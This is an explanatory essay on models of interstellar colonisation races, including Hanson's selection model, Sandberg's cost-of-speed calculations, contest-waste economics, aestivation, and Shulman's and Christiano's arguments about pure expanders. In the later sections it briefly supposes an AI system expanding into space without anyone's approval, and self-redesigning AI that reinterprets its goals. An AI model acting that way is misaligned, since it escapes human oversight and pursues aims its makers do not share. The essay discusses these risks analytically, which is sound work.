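Even colonists with the best strategy sometimes fall behind the front because they happen to land late or fly slowly. Most of the colonised region eventually lies far behind the front, so how these colonists respond matters more for the region as a whole than what the few leaders do. Hanson assumes they value a landing by the number of successors they can expect from it, weighted by how good those successors' positions will be. To count successors behind the front, he multiplies G by Q, the chance that a surviving seed finds an open oasis.

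When nine in ten oases already have colonies, a seed that chooses blindly has a one-in-ten chance of landing at an open one. If its instruments make an occupied oasis only a tenth as likely as an open one to look open, and it picks one that looks open, its chance rises to about 53 per cent. Good telescopes matter little at the empty front, but colonists spend more on them as open oases become scarce.

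Congestion changes other choices too. Colonists behind the front grow for longer before launching and settle for poorer oases. If the sturdiness of seeds is fixed, they also send more of them, more slowly and over shorter distances. Each adjustment makes sense in a crowded region, but together they leave the colonists even farther behind. (The illustration covers only the leading edge. Hanson notes that if the risk per light-year were exactly constant, colonists who cared only about averages would always rather fly on than land in a crowded region, so none would ever land.)

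Colonists who inherited a strong drive to reach the front might keep hurrying after it even with no realistic chance of catching up. The cryptographer Hal Finney objected on an internet discussion list that colonists in that position could be expected to stop trying, because selection plays no part in what colonies do once the front is out of reach. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, compared them to people trapped in a submarine on the seabed. The trapped people's behaviour may make no difference to whether they survive, but they will still try to get out, because their ancestors survived by trying to escape even when things looked hopeless.

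The analogy is persuasive only if colonists inherit a general aim of getting ahead. A designer could just as easily instruct a seed to race until it is a thousand years behind and then settle down, and selection at the front would have little effect on the second half of that instruction. Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that an evolutionary analysis might describe colonists' average behaviour well but explain poorly how they adapt to their surroundings, depending on how their tendencies are encoded. In that chapter, colonists who fall behind hurry and also seek risk. They would trade a middling speed for a gamble between very fast and very slow, because only the fast outcome could return them to the front.

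### What the fire leaves

Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire because colonists would pass over resources that can't support the lowest growth rate they will tolerate. In his illustration, that rate is about 7 per cent a year. Colonists might strip the best asteroids but ignore a giant planet whose gas takes centuries to extract, much as a fire burns dry twigs and leaves thick trunks. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light might also take too long to be worthwhile.

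A reader of *Burning Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1999) asked what would be burned, since settlers could hardly destroy the atoms they used. Hanson replied in the paper that the wave uses up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a new launch site. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for example, the wave might leave a system with many asteroids and few comets. Most of what remained would still be usable by settlers who did not need to grow quickly. The equations do not determine how much of the total value a race would destroy.

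Slower colonists could follow and use what the first wave left behind. Finney proposed a second wave that specialised in these leftovers, and Hanson agreed that there might be a third and a fourth. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a second wave that started from the same place and moved at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would have covered about half the first one's volume at any given time. Hanson (2000) expected most permanent settlers to come from such waves rather than from front-runners who changed their habits. He also conceded that life probably does fill every niche eventually, but said it was hard to know when.

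To explain why astronomers see no aliens, Hanson proposed that such a wave once passed through our region. The idea fits a survey he cites of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1 per cent of the light from each. If the idea is right, astronomers should eventually find a wall of fresh colonisation at some distance, a shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth, and perhaps wrecked seeds. Hanson later helped develop a different explanation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) considers civilisations that expand indefinitely and visibly change the space they occupy, so the empty sky suggests that none has reached us yet. The selection argument is much the same. Without wide coordination, something that halts expansion in one place will rarely halt it everywhere.

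### Colonists who stay

The biggest change in the 2008 chapter concerns the region behind the front. In the 1998 version, this region was mostly quiet, with a few stragglers trying to leave. Hanson pointed out that a launch might leave a little of a colony's capital unused, and that the remaining colonists might give up on the front and settle down. If a few settled at every oasis, the whole region would soon be well developed. If they settled at only a few oases, they could send seeds to the deserted ones nearby, and filling the region would take only a little longer.

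Selection at the front only weakly disfavors leaving resources behind. In the illustration, a colony that leaves 1 per cent of its resources for settlers launches 990 seeds instead of 1,000. Its family arrives about two years late over 1,000 light-years, and falls one generation behind only after more than 100,000 light-years. Random differences in where seeds land could easily hide such a small disadvantage.

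Hanson also assumes that settlers can keep what they have, because even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to take it. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort, but they would not capture its resources. Who holds a region long after the wave has passed therefore depends on which colonists were at the front when it came through, how often they left settlers behind and how soon those settlers began to spread.

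This makes the model less informative about most of colonised space than it first appears. Selection at the front lets the model predict how fast colonists move and how little they spend on luxuries, but settling down goes against that selection. Hanson therefore thought the settlers' habits might be somewhat arbitrary, depending on unforeseeable details of how colonists vary. Colonists who do nothing but expand while at the front could leave behind settlers who build cities or calculate pi, if they had even a slight tendency to do so.

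Life at the front would be "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries, like the lives of most wild animals and most people in history. Hanson thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness, and would regard the competition as just the way things are.

The chapter also allows for cooperation within the race. Related colonies might form a "thread", a long path through space that ends at the front. They might agree to keep outsiders away and to avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. The programmer Wei Dai had made a similar suggestion in 1998, in which large regions of related colonists would compete only at their borders. Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors of these regions would stay untouched for long. Threads would not end the race, because those that cooperated best would take up a growing share of the front.

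Hanson estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his full set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants. This is a modest claim for a model that people sometimes cite as a forecast, though he thought such odds would be very good for a prediction a million years ahead.

### What the results depend on

The model depends mainly on five assumptions, one of which is that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases. Hanson (1998) defended this assumption in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, pointing out that the front already moves at the fastest sustainable speed, so the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the illustration, every extra 23 light-years of range takes ten times as many seeds. Wei Dai proposed that colonists elsewhere could shun or attack the descendants of anyone who broke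 the rules, but people who stayed ahead of everyone else might not care. If owners could enforce their claims, colonists could take their time, and the rule that only one seed survives would no longer hold. Their behaviour would then depend on what they valued, which Hanson did not know how to predict.

The model also requires colonies to be autonomous. Hanson (2000) agreed that a single agency in charge of all colonisation could assign the stars in advance and proceed slowly. He compared independent colonists to firms that agree to keep prices high and then secretly undercut one another, a prisoner's dilemma that intelligence or foresight does not remove. The front would move at its maximum speed only if some colonists could break an agreement to go slower and get away with it.

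Whether colonists can escape central control depends on when they leave. While the economy near Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, richer and more advanced forces can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth there slows, a fast-moving group with a long lead is practically impossible to catch. Hanson writes that by then "the competition genie would be out of the bottle". Any central control over the frontier would therefore have to be in place before colonists with a wide range of aims had spread out.

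Selection also requires colonists' values to vary, either from the start or through later changes. Finney (2000) objected that engineers could prevent later changes by building principles into the first colonies and using cryptographic checks to ensure that every copy kept them, perhaps for longer than the expected history of the universe. If all colonists began with the same aims and copied them faithfully, there would be no differences in values to select among, so selection would not produce single-minded front-runners or hurried stragglers.

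Faithful copying does not prevent selection if the first colonists already differ. One or two families determined to win might be enough, given sufficient generations. Hanson (2000) also thought the size of the seeds might matter. A large seed could carry plenty of extra information with little disadvantage, but selection might strip a small one of burdensome features such as "a memory of human desires". That seems a real danger only if such a memory takes up a noticeable part of the seed.

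Hanson's model assumes that technology is fixed. If designs kept improving, colonists who left later could overtake the front with better seeds, and the steady wave, in which each generation at the edge repeats the strategy of the last, would break up. Hanson justifies the assumption by setting the model in a period when technology is close to its physical limits and everyone has access to it. He also assumes that neighbouring oases gain little from developing their resources together. In recent history, people far behind a frontier have competed well with those on it because large, established economies are more productive. A similar advantage in space would let the older regions catch up.

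The last assumption, that the race continues for many generations, is the easiest to challenge with numbers. A wave that advances 69 light-years per generation would need about 1,450 generations to cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide. Hanson (2000) said the big question was how strongly selection would shape the colonists, and asked engineering-minded readers to estimate how fast colonies could grow, how many resources each seed would require and how often seeds would fail.

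In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out several of these quantities for flights between galaxies. They argued that colonists need not hop from star to star, because a distant galaxy takes longer to reach than a near one but is no harder to reach, apart from the risk of collision. They estimated that launching 40 small probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would be enough for one to reach even the most distant galaxy within range. This implies about one fatal collision per four billion light-years, compared with one per ten light-years in the illustration. On arrival, a probe could build copies of itself and send them to all the stars in the galaxy at almost the same time.

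In the extreme case, only two steps would then separate the original culture from its farthest colonies. Selection would have little time to act, and Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that colonists would have no tendency to become wasteful. Their estimate depends heavily on the amount of dust between galaxies. They named this and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, it would be difficult to reach galaxies beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours. Space inside a galaxy is also much dustier, so the first flights might need staging posts.

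If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, the long selection of values in the 1998 model may never start. Competition could still be fierce, because they also describe civilisations that would be content to leave the universe alone but claim it anyway, for fear that somebody else will get there first. Incentives alone would drive that race, and it could begin with the first launch.

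## How much a race would waste

A race for other galaxies could be fierce and still use up very little of them. Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of the resources colonists would destroy, though the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests it would be most of them. The fraction depends largely on how much of a star's resources colonists can use before they launch.

Suppose a colony captures all the light of a star like the Sun for 100 years, uses it to make seeds and then dies out. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so the colony has used about one fifty-millionth of the remaining light. A wave of such colonies could be as focused on spreading as those in Hanson's model and still leave almost all of the galaxy's energy unused. But if colonists could turn whole stars into energy within the same 100 years, they might leave almost nothing.

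Devoting some resources to speed would make sense even without rivals. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and slow craft will never get to them. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, craft launched at 50% of the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, while those launched at 99% could reach about 4.1 billion. A singleton would therefore probably build fast craft too. A race wastes only the resources that actors use to get ahead of one another, beyond what a singleton would have used.

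### The price of speed

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated how fast a group can go with a given stock of resources. Suppose the group owns a total mass R and can turn mass into energy without loss. It builds probes of mass m from a fraction f of R and uses the rest as launch energy, which gives it

N = fR/m

probes and (1 − f)Rc² of energy. Bringing one probe up to speed v takes (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the factor by which a moving clock runs slow. Dividing the energy equally among the probes gives γ − 1 = (1 − f)/f, so

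γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

A kilogram of probe therefore takes γ kilograms of resources in all, one for the probe itself and γ − 1 for its launch.

| Fraction built into probes | Speed | Years to cross 10 million light-years | Resources per kg of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866c | 11.55 million | 2 kg |
| 0.1 | 0.995c | 10.05 million | 10 kg |
| 0.01 | 0.99995c | 10.0005 million | 100 kg |

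Going from the first row to the second takes five times the resources and saves 1.5 million years. The next step takes ten times as much again and saves about 50,000 years, or half of one per cent of the journey. Using still more resources could save at most another 500 years, because the probe already arrives only 500 years after the light from its launch.

High speed also takes few resources compared with what there is to win. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system would be enough to send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, a little under a thousandth of the Moon's mass, to each of ten billion stars in the galaxy at about 0.96c. Armstrong and Sandberg, who assumed less efficient machinery, found that sending a 30-gram payload to every galaxy within range would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne payloads, the worst case would take 11,400 years of output,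 about two millionths of what the Sun has left.

Slower flights take even less energy. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a 10-kilogram probe moving at 0.01c has an energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a square kilometre facing the Sun near the Earth's orbit receives in nine hours. Large ships at extreme speeds need far more. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers vessels 100 metres across with a γ of about 10,000, and estimates that the entire output of a star like the Sun could accelerate tens of thousands of them. That is few for a galaxy with more than 100 billion stars.

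But diminishing returns on speed keep waste low only if something stops the racers from trying to outspend each other. If two groups leave the same place on the same day and the first to arrive takes everything, arriving 50 minutes earlier wins a galaxy as surely as arriving 50,000 years earlier. Either group would spend ten times as many resources on a slightly faster probe, since even that probe would use almost nothing compared with what the galaxy contains.

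### Limits on the bidding

High-speed probes need many more resources than the table suggests because they have to brake. According to Sandberg, a probe that brakes with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload if it travels at 0.866c, and 19.9 times as much at 0.995c. Each kilogram of the probe also takes more resources to launch at higher speeds, so delivering one kilogram of payload takes about 7.5 kilograms of resources at 0.866c, 200 at 0.995c and 20,000 at 0.99995c. With a fusion rocket, the probe would have to weigh about 64,000 times as much as its payload even at 0.866c. A probe that could brake against a galaxy's magnetic field would save most of these extra resources.

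Dust also limits how fast a probe can travel, because at these speeds a grain hits with enough energy to break a small probe apart. Sandberg uses the energy that holds diamond together, about 66 megajoules per kilogram, as a rough upper limit on what any ordinary material could withstand. For a grain of 2.5 micrograms, this limits a one-kilogram probe to about 0.63c and a ten-kilogram probe to about 0.97c. A group with enough resources could therefore, in principle, keep sending faster probes by making them heavier.

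Heat eventually limits the speed of heavy probes as well. The thin gas between the stars hits a fast craft like a beam of protons. At 0.866c it delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times as much as sunlight at the Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12. A long thin cylinder could reach a γ of about 96 because it has little frontal area for its size. Sandberg treats these as limits for molecular matter, and a tougher kind of structure might do better.

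The speed of light also protects the first to launch toward a nearby target. A probe that travels at 0.995c to a star 100 light-years away arrives about six months after the light from its launch, so a rival that launches seven months later can't overtake it, however much it spends. Over 10 million light-years, the same probe arrives about 50,000 years behind its light, so a fast enough probe could launch thousands of years later and still overtake it. Spending more on speed therefore helps mainly in races for distant targets.

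Racers have a reason to wait if a faster probe launched later could arrive first. Sandberg notes that over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Groups that expect their technology to improve might all hold back until it stops improving, and then the one with the most resources could match every rival probe with a faster one. A weaker group could still win a few targets by concentrating on them, but only if the stronger group didn't find out and do the same. If everyone could see what everyone else had, the weaker group would have little reason to use resources on a race it was sure to lose. Secrecy makes waste more likely because it gives the weaker group a chance of winning some targets.

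### Taking what is near before going far

A group can use nearby resources to travel faster. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light-years away. The first starts with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and gets there in 240 years at 0.83c. If the second leaves immediately, it can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If it first collects nearby resources and then uses them all for a single trip, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to collect for at least seven years but leave before 40 years have passed.

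The example assumes matter is spread evenly through space, at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. In seven years at 0.55c, the second group would get less than four light-years from home, and the nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the group would also need about 40 years to turn what it had found into fuel, which would use up the whole margin. The strategy is much more convincing over millions of light-years, where a delay of 40 years, or even 4,000, hardly matters.

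Sandberg calls the first group's plan a major strategic mistake, because the group could have sent faster probes to take the same nearby resources before its rival. Once both sides understand this, each has a reason to seize everything nearby and convert it into speed. How much they would convert depends on the highest speed their probes can survive. The radius of the region they need to harvest grows only with the cube root of γ. At a γ of 100 million, where even the universe's faint background radiation would damage a probe, the radius would be 464 times the one needed for a γ of 2. The volume would be 100 million times as large, but Sandberg considers it very small compared with the space the probes could reach.

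He concludes that his analysis does not support the view that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources. His result depends on the assumption that nobody can take resources from whoever claims them first. A defender who is about to lose could destroy its own resources so that the invader gains nothing from the attack. This would deter an invader who wants the resources, but not one who mainly wants to stop a rival from having them. It also would not prevent two fleets from fighting over an unclaimed star that they reach at about the same time.

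### Buying a larger share

Sandberg also allows for an exception. Once both groups' probes travel as fast as they safely can, chance may determine which group's probe arrives first. A group can then improve its odds by launching more probes, and it might even be worth launching some that will most likely fail.

Economists have a standard model for this kind of competition, named after Gordon Tullock. Suppose two actors each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They burn some of what they own, and then divide the second galaxy in proportion to how much each has burned. If A burns a and B burns b, measured in galaxies, A ends up with

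0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

A benefits from burning a little more as long as it gains more of the second galaxy than it loses of the first. Its gain per extra unit burned is b/(a + b)², and when both burn equal amounts, this falls to the break-even point of 1 at a = b = 0.25. So each burns half its holdings, they split the second galaxy evenly, and both finish with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without burning anything, each would have a whole one. The competition destroys a quarter of the two galaxies' combined resources and leaves their shares equal.

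The model extends to n actors competing for a prize V. Let an actor that spends x get a share proportional to xʳ, where r measures how strongly extra spending increases the share. When everyone spends the same amount x, one more unit of spending gains an actor rV(n − 1)/(n²x). Setting this equal to 1 and adding up over all the actors gives

total spending = r · V · (n − 1)/n

| r | Two actors burn | Ten actors burn | A hundred actors burn |
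|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% of the prize | 0.9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The number of actors matters much less than r, which measures how strongly spending affects each actor's share of the prize. Two actors waste half the prize when r is 1, whereas a hundred waste only 1 per cent when r is 0.01. At an r of 1, an actor that spends twice as much as an equal rival gets two thirds of the prize. At 0.1 it gets only about 52 per cent, so it has little reason to spend more.

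The formula applies only up to r = n/(n − 1). Beyond that, equal spending would leave every actor worse off than if it had stayed out, so each has to vary its spending unpredictably. Two actors would then together spend, on average, about as much as the prize is worth.

Competitors also can't burn more than they own. If the two owners of one galaxy competed for a hundred others at an r of 1, the formula implies that they would burn fifty galaxies, but they have only one. They would presumably burn nearly all of it, which is about 1 per cent of the total at stake. A single round of competition for a prize much larger than what the competitors own can therefore waste only a small share of it. The loss becomes serious if the winners then compete for more galaxies by burning the ones they just won.

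### What determines r

The value of r depends partly on where the competitors start. It is very low when two civilisations begin far apart and expand towards each other. If one uses ten times the resources per kilogram of probe to travel at 0.99995c instead of 0.995c, it covers 50.1 per cent of the distance between them before they meet, instead of half. Over that range, r is about 0.002, and by the formula two actors would waste only about 0.1 per cent of the prize.

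The contest is very different when actors set out from the same place, because a slight advantage in speed wins every target in a given direction. This makes r very high until both sides reach the speed limit. After that, r depends on what other advantages they can gain by spending more. AI systems racing out of the Solar System would start from practically the same place.

One reason to expect little waste is that a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. If a dozen probes make it nearly certain that one arrives in good condition and on time, a thousand more add almost nothing. In that case, r falls close to zero once everyone has sent enough probes.

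But speed isn't the only thing that more resources can buy. If random delays spread the arrivals over several years, the side with more probes is more likely to have the earliest one, and r stays near 1. A group could also send escorts to destroy rival probes, or enough warships to win a battle for each star, and in a battle a modest advantage in numbers can be decisive. Even actors that never fight might have to keep large forces in case somebody else does. (An actor prepared to threaten a ruinous war may also bargain its way to a larger share, which is a different kind of advantage.)

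Waste also depends on how quickly actors can extract energy. A race across the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years at nearly the speed of light. If racers could use only starlight, capturing all the light from a star like the Sun for that long would consume just seven billionths of its mass-energy. To burn most of a galaxy, they would need a way to turn matter directly into energy, such as dropping it into very small black holes, which according to theory would radiate the energy back out. Sandberg's speed formula assumes perfect conversion of this kind, which makes high speeds feasible but would also let racers burn whole stars.

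The competitors would also need unclaimed galaxies to race for. If craft can fly straight to the farthest reachable galaxies, the first ones launched will have claimed nearly everything by the time colonies in the galaxies in between have energy to spare. If the practical range is only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, each new colony will find unclaimed galaxies within reach, and rivals about to take them. Each galaxy colonised along the way could then become fuel for the next round of launches.

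### How many hops the journey takes

A rough calculation supports Armstrong and Sandberg's point that selection needs many hops. Suppose 1 per cent of colonies are of a wasteful type that founds 10 per cent more successors per generation than the others. After three generations, 1.3 per cent of colonies would be wasteful, and reaching half would take about 48 generations. To reach half in three, each wasteful colony would have to found 4.6 times as many successors as each of the others. So two or three generations would make wasteful colonists common only if their advantage were huge or they were common at the start.

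Longer journeys might still need stops. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so stopping and launching again lets it get farther. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong showing that a probe launched at 0.5c could get 86 per cent farther by relaunching every billion years. The gain is 60 per cent at 0.8c, and smaller still for probes very close to the speed of light. Each stop adds a generation of probes, but it needn't use much material, because only one probe has to go on, or a few in case some fail.

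The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* proposes probes that gather matter and multiply in flight, rather than only after arrival, so that many generations pass without a stop and a swarm reaches an entire galaxy at once. An ordinary probe that arrived 10,000 years earlier could by then have settled only stars within 10,000 light-years of its landing site. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the swarm would reach most of the other stars first.

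Such a swarm could carry a whole society, with time and a strong incentive to make its craft faster. The matter it collected would be nearly at rest, so to use it, the swarm would have to accelerate some of it to its own speed and throw the rest backwards, making the discarded matter harder for later arrivals to use. The post concludes that this kind of race might burn a large share of all reachable resources, perhaps most of them, as rocket fuel.

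A reader replied that picking up matter at that speed takes a great deal of energy, which would slow the probe. Raising a probe's speed from 0.99c to 0.999c multiplies its kinetic energy by about three and a half but shortens the journey by less than 1 per cent. A probe that zigzagged between fuel sources, at an average of eight degrees off a straight course, would lose the entire gain. The post's author agreed that collecting matter would take a lot of energy, but thought a probe could stop rarely enough to keep its average speed above 0.9c. Competition would then favour probes that needed fewer stops and used local fuel more sparingly, which seems less ruinous than the original scenario.

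A race driven by incentives alone need not waste much either. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group might fill most of the universe with "police probes" only to keep its own dissidents from escaping. If it then left the galaxies alone, nearly all the resources would remain.

### Spending energy too early

Using energy now might also be wasteful because it would be worth more later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, started from a limit in physics named after Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

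E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. The cost is proportional to the temperature, so the same energy pays for more computation in a colder universe. The background radiation that fills space is now just under 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its lowest useful temperature, and a joule will go about 10³⁰ times as far.

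A patient civilisation might therefore gather resources, shut down and wait, much as some animals sleep through a hot summer. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this *aestivation* as a reason why astronomers see no aliens. The proposal assumes that civilisations have largely solved their internal coordination problems and can hold their territory against others, but both assumptions may fail in a multipolar race.

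Sandberg attached a warning to his conclusion about waste: bad ground rules made before colonists lose contact could lead to enormous losses, because nobody can enforce an agreement over great distances. He argued that early conflicts, or incentives to use resources before the universe has cooled, could cause losses of a factor of 10³⁰.

An actor that burns 1 per cent of its energy in a race and saves the rest gives up 1 per cent of its eventual computation, even if a joule will yield more computation later. The loss is huge only if competition also makes actors use energy they would otherwise have saved. For example, an actor that expected others to seize its stored energy would do better to run its computations immediately, even if each joule yielded far less computation than it would later.

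Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the argument for waiting. A computer that erases a bit has to put the resulting disorder (entropy) somewhere, and the aestivation paper assumes that it must go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that are not yet in equilibrium and can absorb it. A civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits and put the entropy into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so it gains nothing by waiting for the radiation to cool.

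In their view, waiting would help only once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference within it. If they are right, actors that compute early do not lose the factor of 10³⁰, as long as they keep the entropy in stores they control. Racing actors would still lose whatever they burned as fuel, because exhaust and waste heat escape into open space.

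Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives actors another reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including matter with no usable energy of its own. A civilisation could use such matter to build large insulated containers and trap background radiation inside them. As the universe outside cooled, newly trapped radiation would be colder than the radiation already stored, and the civilisation could run engines on the temperature difference.

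## Whether actors with other aims can expand just as fast

Controlling as much of the universe as possible helps an actor whatever it plans to do there. In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman used this point to argue that pure expanders, which want only to spread as fast as they can, would have very little advantage in a race. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The *Locusts* are pure expanders. The *Eudaimonians* (from the Greek for flourishing) want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could travel at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating those lives.

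If he is wrong and pure expanders always win, nobody else can do much about the far future. If he is right, the two sides might split the universe about evenly. By the Eudaimonians' standards, an even split without waste could be half as good as having the universe to themselves.

### The weight of an instruction

A probe needs a capable AI system, star maps and a large technical library to find its way and build more probes on arrival. These might take up an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) or more. Shulman estimated that instructions for what to do after the race would add perhaps a billionth to this. The probe could instead carry a simple order to obey messages that arrive later.

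Engines, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the data storage, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days' travel.

A rough calculation shows how far off this guess could be before it mattered. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, as in one of Shulman's examples. Each is then up to 10 light-years closer to half of all the targets, and the faster side takes a target from the slower one when its speed makes up for that head start. Within a sphere ten billion light-years in radius, ignoring chance and the expansion of the universe, the results are:

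| Speed lost by the slower side | Lag at the edge | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.96% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 100 light-years | 0.01% |

If the true penalty were a hundred times Shulman's guess, the Eudaimonians would still get nearly half, but at ten thousand times his guess they would get almost nothing.

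Chance makes the outcome less sensitive to the penalty. Shulman noted that uneven distances between stars, collisions and supernovae would affect arrival times far more than a tiny difference in speed. If each side's arrival times varied randomly by about a thousand years, a side that was a hundred years slower would still reach about 47 per cent of equally distant targets first. AI systems leaving the same solar system would have no head start in any direction, so the slower ones could reach a target first only by chance.

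Shulman's argument also requires the universe to be effectively finite. Cosmic expansion puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, which limits how far a small difference in speed can put one side behind. If there were a trillion trillion light-years to cross, a speed penalty of one part in a trillion would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind. The Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything, though the Eudaimonians might keep a region billions of light-years across.

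### Keeping the instruction intact

Living things mutate as they reproduce, but computers can compare copies of a file and repair the differences. Suppose copying flips one bit in a million. A single copy of a one-gigabyte file, which has eight billion bits, would contain about 8,000 errors. If a probe made seven copies and took a majority vote on each bit, an error would survive only if the same bit was flipped in at least four of the seven copies. If the errors were independent, this would happen somewhere in the file about once in every 3.6 trillion rounds of copying, and the seven copies would take up only seven gigabytes.

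In reply to Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that a civilisation with a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of the resources that nobody had burned. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once that oasis had fallen too far behind the front to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

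The answer seems right about self-control. A human settler on a pleasant planet might be tempted to stop early, but a designer could leave that temptation out of a probe. Someone would still need the foresight to write the instruction before launch. Another commenter doubted that anyone would bother, because happy lives in a distant galaxy bring no benefit to the people who sent the probe. The reply was that launching the first probes would take enormous resources, and people would struggle to get excited about sending out pure expanders. Probes with other aims could offer the senders a defensive buffer or send back information. This reply is reassuring about expeditions that a society chooses to launch, but less so about an AI system that starts expanding without anyone's approval.

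Error correction protects only the text of an instruction. An AI system that redesigns itself might preserve a file labelled "goals" perfectly and still interpret it differently afterwards. Checking each new design takes time, and an actor that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks. If checking reduced an actor's growth from 30 to 27 per cent a year, the resources of a rival that skipped the checks would double relative to its own about every 30 years. This handicap would last only while designs kept changing, so it would matter more during rapid technological progress than in a race to other galaxies with mature technology. An actor that skips the checks also risks producing successors that lose interest in expanding.

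Perfect copying is not obviously desirable either. A reader of Shulman's post found it bizarre to dictate a change in values to beings billions of years in the future, who would know much better what they wanted. An instruction to obey later messages would allow for changes of mind, but rivals could forge those messages.

### When to burn a galaxy

Pure expanders may also be more willing to use up resources to expand faster. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do this too at first, whenever the extra speed would increase the total resources they could eventually turn into good lives.

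Suppose burning a galaxy's resources wins an actor *x* more galaxies on average. The Eudaimonians would burn it only if *x* were more than one, while a pure expander would burn it for any gain. The two would therefore act differently only when *x* was between zero and one, and the Eudaimonians would then give up less than one galaxy for each one they saved. As unclaimed galaxies became scarce, *x* would fall, reaching zero at the last ones. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians could therefore stop most of the waste well before the race ended.

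How much would be left depends on the number of stops. Suppose both sides burned every galaxy from which they could launch another flight, and kept only those they reached on the last one. With a single direct flight, they would keep everything they reached. With two flights of equal length, they would keep the outer 87.5 per cent of the region, with ten about 27 per cent, and with a hundred only 3 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights would therefore leave nearly everything intact, even if every actor burned as much as it could at every stop.

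Joe Carlsmith described a less favourable case in a podcast interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*. An actor arrives in a galaxy and can burn it very inefficiently to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. On a journey of two million years, that would save about 20,000 years, which could easily decide who got there first. A pure expander would have no reason to join an agreement against this, so the others would have to bargain from a weak position. They could copy its strategy and keep their share of the territory, but most of that territory might be burnt out by the time they stopped racing. Whether burning more of a galaxy would give this extra speed depends on the physics, and Sandberg's estimates suggest that a galaxy has far more energy than its owner could usefully put into speed.

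### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated a more general form of the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He was concerned with *unaligned* AI systems, which pursue aims their makers or users don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. "Stealing" here means copying. For example, if an unaligned system gets rich by trading shares, an aligned one can make the same kinds of trades for its owner.

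Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each copying its strategy. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AI on average, so humans would end up with 99 per cent of the universe. In the growth formula, copying makes *a* equal to *b*, so the ratio between the two sides does not change.

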